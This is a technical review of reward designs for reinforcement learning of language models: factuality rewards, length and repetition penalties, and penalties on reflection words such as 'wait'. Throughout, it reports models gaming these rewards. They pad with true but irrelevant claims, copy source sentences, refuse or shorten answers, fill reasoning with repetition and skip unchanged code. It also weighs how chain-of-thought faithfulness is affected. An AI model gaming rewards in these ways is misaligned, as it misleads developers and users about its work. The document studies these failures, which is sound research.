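The two main rewards differ in what they check as well as how they grade. VeriScore extracts claims and determines whether the evidence supports each one, while the pass-or-fail reward checks the whole answer for contradictions. Chen, Asai and colleagues therefore tested three intermediate designs.

The first design gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore found support for at least half of an answer's claims. The answers still got worse, so a binary reward alone does not prevent the problem. But an answer could earn this reward with up to half its claims unsupported, so the design is a poor test of penalizing any error.

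The second kept the graded share but gave credit for every claim that the evidence did not contradict, not only for claims it supported. This makes it less sensitive to failed searches, because every answer gets the same reward when the search finds nothing relevant. Even with this change, the model learned to write claims that were true but less relevant, and its AlpacaEval score fell.

The third design best isolates the effect of grading, because it uses the same checking model on the whole answer but asks for a score from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1. Here too, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles of writing. But the instructions define the score as confidence that the answer contains no factual error. An answer with one clear contradiction should score 3 or 4, and one with several should score 0 to 2, so three errors can score the same as ten. A more assured tone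 might also raise the score without changing any facts. The result is evidence against this rating, but the design does not test a penalty for each false claim.

Detector errors may explain part of the difference between the two main rewards. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims with those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on support therefore penalizes many true claims.

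A pass-or-fail reward magnifies such mistakes. If a detector wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, an answer with five true claims passes 77% of the time, and an answer with 20 true claims only 36%. Checking the whole answer for a contradiction with the evidence avoids 20 separate chances of a false alarm, but it misses any false claim that the evidence doesn't cover.

The comparison also left out the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the plain share of supported claims. In the earlier experiments, rewarding the plain share had also reduced helpfulness, to a win rate of 43.5%, and adding the relevance term had raised it to 54.4%. The fall on AlpacaEval is therefore evidence against rewarding the plain share, but a graded reward with a relevance term might have avoided it.

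### Short answers and "I don't know"

A pass-or-fail reward has its own easy exploit. A very short answer rarely contradicts anything, and an answer without factual claims never does. Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. In theory, the best policy under a reward r and a KL penalty with weight β gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

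where π_ref is the model before training. All error-free answers have the same reward, so the second factor is the same for all of them and their relative probabilities do not change. A 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presents this preservation of error-free answers as a theoretical result.

Answers can get shorter on average even if training preserves these relative probabilities. Suppose the untrained model writes a long answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time, and 5% of the long answers and 60% of the short ones are error-free. Then 4.5% of all its answers are long and error-free, and 6% are short and error-free. If training removes every answer with an error and changes nothing else, 57% of the remaining answers are short.

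In practice, the strength of the KL penalty mattered. With β = 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell, but with β = 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The description of this test does not name the model, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because the main runs used 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, whose AlpacaEval score hardly changed. The formula does not predict this difference, because at both settings exp(1/β) is so large that the best policy would almost never write an answer with a detected error. Actual training takes a limited number of approximate steps, and a weak KL penalty leaves the model freer to drift towards short answers.

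In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used no KL penalty, and their results show a clearer loss of content. A long answer earned a reward of 1 if a judge model found support for every claim in it, and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 when an answer contained little information, but training still reduced Qwen3-4B's output from 22.6 claims per answer to 14.7 on LongFact, a set of questions that call for detailed replies. Although the share of correct claims rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, the average number of correct claims fell from about 20 to 14. On a harder set of biographies, the trained model refused about 30% of the questions.

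Refusal is a reasonable response when the model doesn't know the answer. After pass-or-fail training, Qwen3-8B replied "I don't know" to 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test about people, places and works of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required a guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the knowledge. But it withheld some correct answers, since the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 20% to 18%.

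The reward alone would favour refusing every question. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, while "I don't know" always earns 1. Wang and colleagues instead give 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 10%. KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, which raises the threshold to 67%. When Amatya and colleagues retested KnowRL, training collapsed into refusals if they used its published learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training.

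### Why enough answers passed

A pass-or-fail reward gives GRPO no signal if every answer in a group fails. Qwen3-8B's biographies originally contained about 21 false claims out of 30, so at first sight almost none should have passed.

However, the training prompts were easier. They came from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and covered many topics besides people's lives. The detector also looked only for contradictions in eight passages, so an answer with several false claims could still earn a 1. False claims probably cluster in the same answers, because a model that knows a subject well gets most of it right. Qwen3 could already express uncertainty, so training had some safe answers to reinforce.

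Even a low pass rate can be enough in a long training run. If only 2% of answers pass, about 85% of groups of eight contain no passing answer, but a batch of 16 prompts still produces two or three useful groups, or nearly 4,800 over 2,000 steps. However, Chen, Asai and colleagues found the pass-or-fail score too inefficient for building supervised or preference data, which suggests that many prompts produced no contrast between answers.

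Wang and colleagues chose prompts so that answers to the same prompt would earn different rewards. For the questions without a reference text, they started from trivia that their base model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. They also used dynamic sampling, which replaces groups of answers whose rewards are all equal.

In *SEVA* (2026), the task was to check whether sources supported a claim and to return an output with several required parts. Nearly all rollouts scored 0 under a pass-or-fail reward, so the training signal vanished. A graded reward for the separate parts restored the differences between rollouts.

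### Later comparisons

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards again in *Only Say What You Know*, this time including the detail and relevance terms in the graded reward. Their score combined the share of claims that were supported with the number of supported claims relative to an expected number. The table gives the averages over five sets of questions.

| Model | Untrained | Graded | Pass-or-fail |
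|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 | 59.47 | 60.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither is consistently better. Luo and colleagues also did not reproduce the large reduction in false claims that Chen, Asai and colleagues reported, from 76.2% to 45.8% in Qwen3-8B's biographies. In their test of the same model on biographies, the supported share was 30.7% before training, 29.7% with the graded reward and 29.6% with the pass-or-fail reward. Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines for their own method, which labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, writes the answer from the reliable steps, and scored 69.11 with Qwen3-8B. Their score does not measure relevance, so it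 does not show whether the graded reward makes answers less helpful.

Results from the graded reward alone have not reproduced well either. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with it for 400 steps, a tenth of the original amount, and updated only a small set of added parameters. The share of claims that were supported rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general questions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. Such a short run is weak evidence of what full training would achieve.

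They also found that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the supported share outweighs the relevance term. In a separate comparison of several methods, 36% of the graded model's biographies contained such claims. Among the methods that gave long answers, this was the lowest share, and the highest was 46%. The reward therefore gives the model an incentive to add irrelevant claims, but there is no evidence from this short run that it had learned to do so.

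*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models answering from supplied documents can also raise the supported share by copying sentences from those documents, which the detector rates as well supported. All the existing methods it tested raised the reward, but two judge models preferred none of the resulting models to the untrained one. A model trained with a version that gives credit only for sentences the model writes itself was about equal to the untrained model.

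Usefulness fell under the pass-or-fail reward in at least one later test. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B a reward of 1 if a judge found no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. The share of answers that met this standard rose from 21.4% to 41.2%. But the answers covered less of the information each question called for (their score fell from 0.459 to 0.334 on a scale of 0 to 1), and the win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8% to 10.8%.

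Adding credit for supported sentences and for relevance brought coverage back only to 0.418. The best balance came from a reward that gave up to 0.4 for covering a checklist written for each question, 0.5 for having no unsupported sentence and up to 0.1 for relevance. With this reward, coverage rose to 0.499 and the creative-writing win rate to 29.2%, while 27.3% of answers had no unsupported sentence. An answer with an unsupported sentence could still earn up to half the maximum reward, so the model no longer had to avoid difficult content to score well.

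## Charging for tokens: length and repetition penalties

Training against false statements often shortened a model's answers as a side effect. Developers of *reasoning models*, which write a long chain of thought before answering, shorten that chain deliberately because each token takes computing time. In an example from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model went through apples, fingers, binary numbers and the Peano axioms before giving the answer to 1 + 1. Many developers subtract a *length penalty* from the reward, treating every token as a mildly unwanted output.

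A model can do without the word "galactic", but it needs some of its tokens to solve a problem. Some developers penalise particular tokens, such as "wait" and other reflection words. A length penalty applies to every token, so the model has to learn during training which ones it can leave out.

### Four answers under three formulas

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalises length only near the point where the software cuts an answer off. An answer of L tokens loses:

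- nothing up to 16,384 tokens
- (L − 16,384) / 4,096 between 16,384 and 20,480 tokens
- 1 at the cut-off of 20,480 tokens

Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, uses the same ramp with a maximum penalty of 0.1. Its scores before the penalty, leaving out a bonus for keeping to one language, are 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one that uses the required format.

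The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 with a penalty that compares each answer with the others for the same prompt. The length term is

s = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

where L_min and L_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest answers in the group. A correct answer gains s, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer gets s only if it is negative, so a short mistake earns no bonus but a long one loses up to 0.5. The developers began training without this term, because it can slow early learning.

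Arora and Zanette also compare answers within a group, but they apply the penalty only to correct ones:

r = c · (1 − α · σ(z)), with z = (L − mean) / std

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the penalty weight. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers to that prompt. The penalty is multiplicative, and it levels off for very long answers because σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) always lies between 0 and 1.

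The table applies the formulas to one group of four answers. It assumes that Magistral's ramp covers the same lengths as DAPO's, that Kimi's length term has a weight of 1 and is added to a task reward of 1 or 0, and that α is 0.2.

| Formula | Correct, 6,144 tokens | Correct, 18,432 | Wrong, 2,048 | Wrong, 18,432 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | 25% |
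| Magistral | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 | 50% |
| Arora and Zanette | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Each formula gives every correct answer a higher reward than any wrong one. But a long attempt may fail, so the last column gives the probability of success at which an attempt of 18,432 tokens has the same expected reward as giving up after 2,048. Under DAPO's formula, a long attempt that succeeds with probability q has an expected reward of 2q − 1.5, while giving up has a reward of −1, so the long attempt has the higher expected reward only if q is above 25%.

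A penalty on long wrong answers therefore encourages the model to give up early on problems it rarely solves. This may be what the designer wants, since tokens spent on a hopeless problem are wasted. But the model can only learn to solve hard problems by attempting them, so the penalty could also keep it from improving on them.

Under Arora and Zanette's formula, giving up never raises the expected reward, but making a shorter, less reliable attempt can. With the rewards in the table, the shorter attempt has the higher expected reward if it is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the longer one. At α = 0.4, the threshold is 79%.

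### Groups where only length varies

If a length penalty applies to wrong answers and every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so the update favours the shortest. Standard GRPO cancels the penalty weight in such a group, so even a tiny penalty produces full-size advantages. DAPO avoids this problem by discarding groups in which all or none of the answers are correct. It also applies no length penalty to answers under 16,384 tokens.

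In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without these protections. In one run, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.3 times the answer's length as a share of the 8,192-token limit, so a full-length attempt needed a 30% chance of success to be worth making. The run still looked successful after 400 of its 1,200 steps, when accuracy on the MATH-500 test had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8% and average length had fallen from 5,553 tokens to 3,279. By the end, accuracy was 68.0% and the average answer had 561 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 30% to zero.

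All eight of their runs with a graded length term on wrong answers collapsed in this way, compared with one of the six that applied no length term to wrong answers or used a pass-or-fail length penalty. The count is less clear-cut than it looks because, for the runs that varied the weight on wrong answers, the printed formula gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, while the text describes the opposite.

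Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to advantages growing without limit as the lengths in an all-wrong group become nearly equal, but dividing by the group's own standard deviation makes this impossible. With two answers of different lengths, the advantages are always +1 and −1, and with their groups of 16, none can exceed √15, or about 3.9. A simpler explanation that fits their results is that the division turns even a difference of a few tokens into a normal-sized advantage, so the pressure to shorten never fades as the answers get shorter.

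The same thing happens when every answer is correct, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. When Arora and Zanette tried dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy fell sharply along with length, so they left the division out. Lee and colleagues kept it and trained twice with a penalty on correct answers only. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens per answer, and the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

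### How much shorter the reasoning gets

Arora and Zanette trained two models with five values of α for only 100 steps each. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with accuracy followed by the average number of tokens. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, MATH500 harder ones, and AIME 2024 competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
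| Untrained | 92.6% / 1,626 | 93.3% / 4,044 | 55.7% / 13,173 |
| α = 0 | 93.6% / 1,346 | 92.7% / 3,340 | 53.7% / 11,725 |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7% / 943 | 92.3% / 3,259 | 56.0% / 10,768 |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7% / 813 | 92.1% / 2,824 | 51.3% / 10,893 |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9% / 249 | 88.3% / 1,978 | 53.3% / 9,209 |
| α = 0.4 | 82.3% / 106 | 83.3% / 1,719 | 51.3% / 9,832 |

Part of the reduction in length comes from reinforcement learning itself, since answers got shorter even at α = 0. Compared with that run, α = 0.2 cut the number of tokens by 82% on the grade-school problems and by 21% on the competition problems. The model lost accuracy mainly on the two easier tests, where it had shortened its answers most. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in its column are too small to interpret. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning alone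 made responses more efficient, and that a length penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy.

DAPO's ramp addresses a different problem, which arose when its developers gave every cut-off answer a low reward and so penalised sound reasoning that merely exceeded the length limit. Leaving cut-off answers out of the update raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Adding the ramp later raised it from 38% to 41%. The developers added their techniques one after another, so this three-point gain measures the ramp's effect only in combination with the earlier changes.

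DAPO also removed a hidden incentive for length. Standard GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers, so each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 1,000. This makes long stretches of gibberish hard to unlearn. DAPO gives every token in the batch equal weight, which added one point of accuracy and made length grow more steadily.

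Many designs from 2025 onwards apply length pressure only to correct answers, and limit its strength. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a length penalty for correct answers only, with a clipped reward and a penalty weight that adapts during training. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of Light-R1 limited the bonus for short correct answers to prevent an early "length collapse". *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a per-token length penalty that is larger for prompts the model solves more often.

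Lee and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a method that rewards brevity only in correct answers and measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers. The method raises the weight on brevity by 2% at a time while accuracy holds, and lowers it by 5% when accuracy drops by two points or more. The trained model scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per answer, 62% fewer than before training. Average accuracy was stable, but it fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels, where problems need the most reasoning.

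A pass-or-fail length penalty can also work. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut answers off at a length limit. They report over 70% shorter output with higher accuracy than any earlier method they compared. They attribute accuracy losses in earlier work to poor optimisation rather than crude penalties. In training, they normalise rewards over the whole batch, which avoids magnifying small differences within a single group.

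A length penalty on every answer does not always cause collapse. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) used a penalty equal to 0.5 times the answer's length divided by the maximum length. This improved accuracy and efficiency on a task about flawed stories with two possible answers. The paper suggests that such a penalty may be harder to balance in long-form writing, where length is part of the product.

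*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests whether penalising individual reasoning steps helps. Across six benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% accuracy and 5,146 tokens with a penalty on the whole answer, and 46.5% and 4,367 tokens with an adaptive penalty on each step. But the second version also rewarded good steps, and that reward alone gave 45.7% and 6,613 tokens. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the reward, while the adaptive penalty shortened the answers without lowering accuracy.

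### Short answers that were right by luck

Length penalties on correct answers are based on the assumption that a short correct answer shows good reasoning. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues tested this assumption with two 30-billion-parameter models in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026). They cut each finished chain of thought to its first 90% and had the model complete it several times. If the reasoning had already settled the answer, nearly all the completions should have reached that answer.

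For short correct answers to hard problems, only about 74% of the completions were correct on average. The shorter the original answer, the less one could infer about its reasoning from its result. This was also true of wrong answers, many of which contained reasoning that could still lead to the right result.

The effect can reverse the intended ranking. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with α = 0.2, the short correct answer in the earlier table gets 0.95 and the long one 0.85. If the short answer's kind of reasoning succeeds 74% of the time, it earns 0.70 on average. The longer reasoning earns more on average if it succeeds at least 83% of the time, but training on that group still favours the short answer. Over many rollouts, the failures of short guesses also count against them, so luck alone doesn't bias the average update. But luck makes each update noisier, and the penalty gives the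 largest rewards to the answers whose correctness is least reliable.

Qian and colleagues replace each answer's reward with the average correctness of eight completions, which roughly doubles the computation for rollouts. Without a length term, one of the models reached 95.4% on AIME 2026, compared with 91.5% for ordinary GRPO and 89.6% before training. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on the AIME tests, so all the scores after training are somewhat inflated.

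They then added a bonus for short answers, but only for answers that still had a positive advantage under the new reward. The resulting checkpoints balanced accuracy and length better than GRPO with Arora and Zanette's penalty, over the range they covered. However, none averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem, even with a very large bonus, whereas GRPO with the penalty went below 15,000 but lost accuracy. The model apparently had much less room to shorten its answers once lucky guesses stopped earning the bonus.

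A strict token budget can cause a similar problem. According to Qian and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K2.5, a 2026 successor to Kimi k1.5, found that a model trained under a budget could not make use of more tokens on hard problems. The developers therefore switched the budget on and off periodically during training.

### What else changes when reasoning gets shorter

A chain of thought also lets people check how a model reached its answer, and a penalty on tokens might teach the model to leave out the parts people most want to see. In early 2026, two researchers tested this by using Arora and Zanette's formula to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems. They also tested 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained.

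The main test used 5,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Each model answered every question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. In the cases where the model switched to the suggested option, the researchers counted its reasoning as *faithful* if a judge model found that it gave the hint as a reason for the answer.

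Faithfulness rose as the reasoning got shorter, roughly in proportion to the reduction in tokens on mathematics problems. Short answers had tended to be more faithful even before training, but this explained only part of the increase. In the most heavily shortened Qwen3 model, about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers adjusted for the change in length. When asked afterwards whether the hint had influenced the answer, models trained with the penalty also acknowledged its influence more often.

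An earlier test on some of the same models had suggested the opposite. It searched the reasoning for words such as "professor", so it also counted answers that mentioned the hint but claimed not to rely on it. When the two researchers used that method, they got similar figures for all but one model. The result therefore depends on the definition of faithfulness, and it also changed considerably with where the hint appeared in the prompt. The researchers found no convincing explanation for the increase. They tested only small models, and they could not shorten the reasoning below about 15% of its original length without damaging the models' abilities.

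The penalty also seemed to make the Qwen3 model less thorough. Given a text of 2,500 tokens with one misspelled word, the model originally checked word by word and found the right number of errors in 94% of attempts. After training with α = 0.4, its success rate fell to 84%. In half of the failures, it had considered whole paragraphs at a time and reported no errors. When instructed to work step by step, it went back to checking word by word. With about 100 attempts per model, the drop could be partly due to chance.

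In a programming task, the model had to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete result. After training with the length penalty, it often moved the function correctly but left out the unchanged code after it. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing, the model included that part and its success rate recovered. The model was still making the necessary edits but skipping code it only had to copy, so a user who pasted in the result would have lost working code. A judge model could not detect the omission from the chain of thought.

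Other side effects were small. On requests involving fraud or deception, the models more often refused curtly instead of explaining why, but overall refusal rates barely changed. In 100 ordinary chatbot conversations, a judge model found no clear difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

### Rewarding length and penalising repetition

Some researchers have rewarded length instead. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* began with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and no length term. The reasoning grew until it filled the 16,000-token window, and accuracy fell because answers ran out of room. To control the growth, the researchers made the reward depend on length:

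R = r_L + ½ (r_0 − r_L) · (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

The reward moves smoothly from r_0 for an empty answer to r_L at the maximum length L_max, with separate values of r_0 and r_L for correct and wrong answers. It falls with length for correct answers and rises with length for wrong ones, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it has not found a solution. An answer that reaches L_max gets a fixed penalty.

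Suppose a wrong answer's reward rises with length from −1 to 0, and the limit is 16,000 tokens. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens earns −0.85 and one of 12,000 earns −0.15. A model that cannot solve the problem can therefore gain 0.70 by adding 8,000 tokens of any kind to the shorter answer. With enough training, an 8-billion-parameter model began to fill its reasoning on hard questions with repetition. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

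Length alone isn't enough to tell repetition from better reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model trained with the same kind of reward, reports that responses gradually grew longer and interprets this as a sign of more thorough exploration, but repetition would also make them longer.

The remedy was a penalty on repeated *n-grams*, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. The software applies it to the repeated tokens themselves, with a low discount factor. To keep a high one for the correctness reward, the researchers used PPO with a value network and changed its advantage formula:

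A_t = Σ_l Σ_m γ_m^l · r_(m, t+l) − V(s_t)

Here m is the kind of reward, r_(m, t+l) is the reward of that kind received l tokens after token t, and V(s_t) is the network's estimate of the total reward still to come. Since γ is 0.99 for repetition and 1 for correctness, a penalty on a repeated token late in a long answer hardly affects the first tokens, while the reward for a correct result counts in full for every token.

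With the repetition penalty, the model scored better on the test problems and wrote shorter chains of thought. But when accuracy was low, more answers fell under the rule that rewards length, so repetition increased and the penalty had to be stronger to contain it. A fixed penalty weight may therefore be too weak on hard problems even if it works on easy ones.

The researchers also tried a low discount factor for the correctness reward. The model then switched approaches more often, quickly abandoned any that did not lead straight to an answer, and became less accurate. They attribute this to only the last tokens before a correct answer receiving much credit, so that training undervalued the earlier steps that led to the answer.

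## Counting stray words: reflection markers and mixed languages

A length penalty applies equally to every token, but a developer can instead count and penalise only particular unwanted words. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, did this with Mellum2, released in May 2026. The company penalised "wait", "actually", "hmm", "let me think" and similar *marker words*, which usually indicate that a model is reconsidering what it just wrote.

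### Reasoning in the wrong place

Mellum2 has a Thinking version, which writes a chain of thought before its answer, and an Instruct version, which should answer directly and briefly. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe an early training run in which the Instruct version began to reason inside its answers. One mathematics answer from late in that run has several sentences in a row that begin with "wait", and in one of them the model proposes to "check online".

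Their remedy multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks in three tiers as the number of marker words grows. They have not published the factors or the word counts at which the factor changes. The penalty applies only to tasks where the words don't belong in the output, so the Thinking version's reasoning on mathematics and logic problems is exempt.

Within a tier, another "wait" doesn't change the penalty. The effect of the same factor also depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose the strictest tier halves the reward. Mellum2's training compares each of 16 answers with the mean of the other 15. If 12 of the others are correct and free of marker words, their mean is 0.8, so a correct answer full of "wait" has an advantage of −0.3. If only three of the others are correct, the mean is 0.2 and the same answer has an advantage of +0.3. Training therefore discourages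 visible reasoning on easy prompts but still reinforces it on hard ones.

In mathematics rollouts from near the end of training, the average answer contained 7.3 marker words in the run without the penalty and 0.6 in the final run with it, a twelvefold drop. The rate per 1,000 characters fell by a factor of 3.6, from 0.75 to 0.21. The count fell more than the rate because the answers also got shorter, from about 9,700 characters to about 2,900, as calculated by dividing the counts by the rates. At the original rate, the shorter length alone would have removed 70% of the marker words.

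JetBrains wanted brief answers, so the shorter answers are part of the success. They are also some evidence that the model did not just reword its answers, because replacing "wait" with an unlisted synonym would not have made them shorter. But the two runs may have differed in more than the penalty, and Kojic and colleagues do not report accuracy for the run without it. The final Instruct version solved 41.7% of problems from two recent AIME competitions, up from 29.9% before reinforcement learning, so the penalty did not prevent improvement, though it may have limited it.

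### Penalising more reflection than average

JetBrains adapted its penalty from ARLCP, a method that Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*. They designed it after finding that models use more marker words on harder problems, and more in wrong answers to AIME problems than in correct ones. They concluded that excessive reflection traps models in unproductive loops, but the difficulty of the problems could cause both the marker words and the errors.

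The reward is

r = C · (1 − α₁ · σ(z_R) − α₂ · σ(z_L))

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term z_R measures how far the answer's number of marker words lies above the average for correct answers to the same prompt, in standard deviations, and z_L does the same for its length. The function σ converts each into a number between 0 and 1, as in Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The two weights depend on how many marker words the answer contains.

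| Marker words in the answer | Weight on marker words, α₁ | Weight on length, α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 41 to 80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More than 80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The weights always add up to 0.2, so a correct answer keeps at least 80% of its reward. An answer of average length with an average number of marker words loses 0.1 in every row. Only the split between the two penalties changes. The length penalty has more weight on easy problems, where answers contain few marker words, and the marker-word penalty has more weight on hard problems. The weight on marker words is highest for the answers that contain the most of them, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as permitting more reflection on complex problems.

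Because the weights depend on each answer's own count of marker words, adding one can raise the reward. Suppose the correct answers in a group average 100 marker words with a standard deviation of 20. An answer that has 80 marker words and is one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.100. Adding one more "wait" moves it into the bottom row of the table, where length has less weight, so it loses only 0.078.

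The next table shows average changes over five mathematics tests for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| ARLCP | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| Both weights fixed at 0.1 | +5.5 | −47.5% |
| Marker-word penalty only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length penalty only | +1.4 | −58.1% |
| ARLCP with standard GRPO | −2.7 | −65.2% |

The adaptive weights added little to the fixed ones. Penalising marker words gave much better accuracy than penalising length, but shortened the answers less. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ARLCP raised accuracy by 2.7 points and reduced length by 35.0%.

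These gains do not show that the model reasons better with fewer marker words. Rewarding correctness alone can raise accuracy, and Yu and colleagues did not include a run that did only that. Their tests also limited the model to about 16,000 tokens. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME problems, so it probably reached the limit on some of them. Shorter answers avoid the limit, but that cannot explain why the length penalty alone helped accuracy so little, since it shortened answers more than ARLCP did.

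The last row shows a problem that also occurs with length penalties. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies small reward differences between correct answers. Yu and colleagues' main method omits this division, as does Mellum2's.

In one example from the paper, the 7-billion-parameter model used 9,713 tokens and 115 marker words on a problem before training, and 1,479 tokens and 8 marker words on the same problem after training. The number of marker words fell by a factor of 14, but their rate only about halved, from 11.8 to 5.4 per 1,000 tokens.

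The 13-word list includes "but", "however" and "check", which have many uses besides reconsidering. It omits "maybe", which Yu and colleagues found among the most frequent reflection words in all three of the other models they examined. A model could therefore lower its count by switching to "maybe", and the count would not reveal the switch.

### Penalising too little reflection

*REA-RL* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) penalised answers with too few marker words. The team had first trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using GRPO and a length reward like Kimi k1.5's. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the model used 69% fewer tokens after training, but its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 86.0%. The average distance between its marker words rose from about 105 tokens to 814. In one example, the trained model planned a solution in 103 tokens, made an error and never checked it.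 On AIME 2024, the average distance rose only from 85 to 99 tokens. Deng and colleagues' explanation is that the model needs to reflect to solve hard problems.

They added the term

R = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

where D is the number of marker words divided by the number of tokens. D₀.₂ is the density that the lowest fifth of answers in the training data fall below. An answer with half that density loses 0.5, and one with no marker words loses 1, as much as a correct answer earns. Above the threshold, more marker words bring no benefit. The list contains "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", and the software counts a tight cluster of them as one.

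The table gives accuracy and length averaged over five mathematics tests, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens, compared with untrained | Tokens between marker words, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80.4% | 100% | 105 |
| Correctness | 81.2% | 102% | 98 |
| Correctness and length | 76.9% | 57% | 814 |
| Correctness, length and reflection | 82.1% | 72% | 142 |

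In the last run, Deng and colleagues also stopped rewarding wrong answers for being short, so the reflection term may not be the only cause of the recovery. A model can also satisfy this term without checking anything. If the threshold were one marker word per 150 tokens, a 150-token answer could avoid the penalty with a single "but". Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the term encourages reflection indiscriminately.

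Another of their experiments suggests that the position of a check matters more than its wording. A 32-billion-parameter model located the first correct answer in each chain of thought, and the software removed everything after it. This saved 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. Cutting every chain to its first 80% saved the same amount, but accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.5%. A word count treats a "wait" the same wherever it appears, even though much of the reasoning after the first correct answer was unnecessary and the reasoning before it was often essential.

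Each penalty uses marker words as a proxy. Kojic and colleagues treat them as a sign of reasoning in a reply that should contain none. Yu and colleagues treat an above-average number as a sign of repetitive reasoning, and Deng and colleagues treat a very low density as a sign of missing checks.

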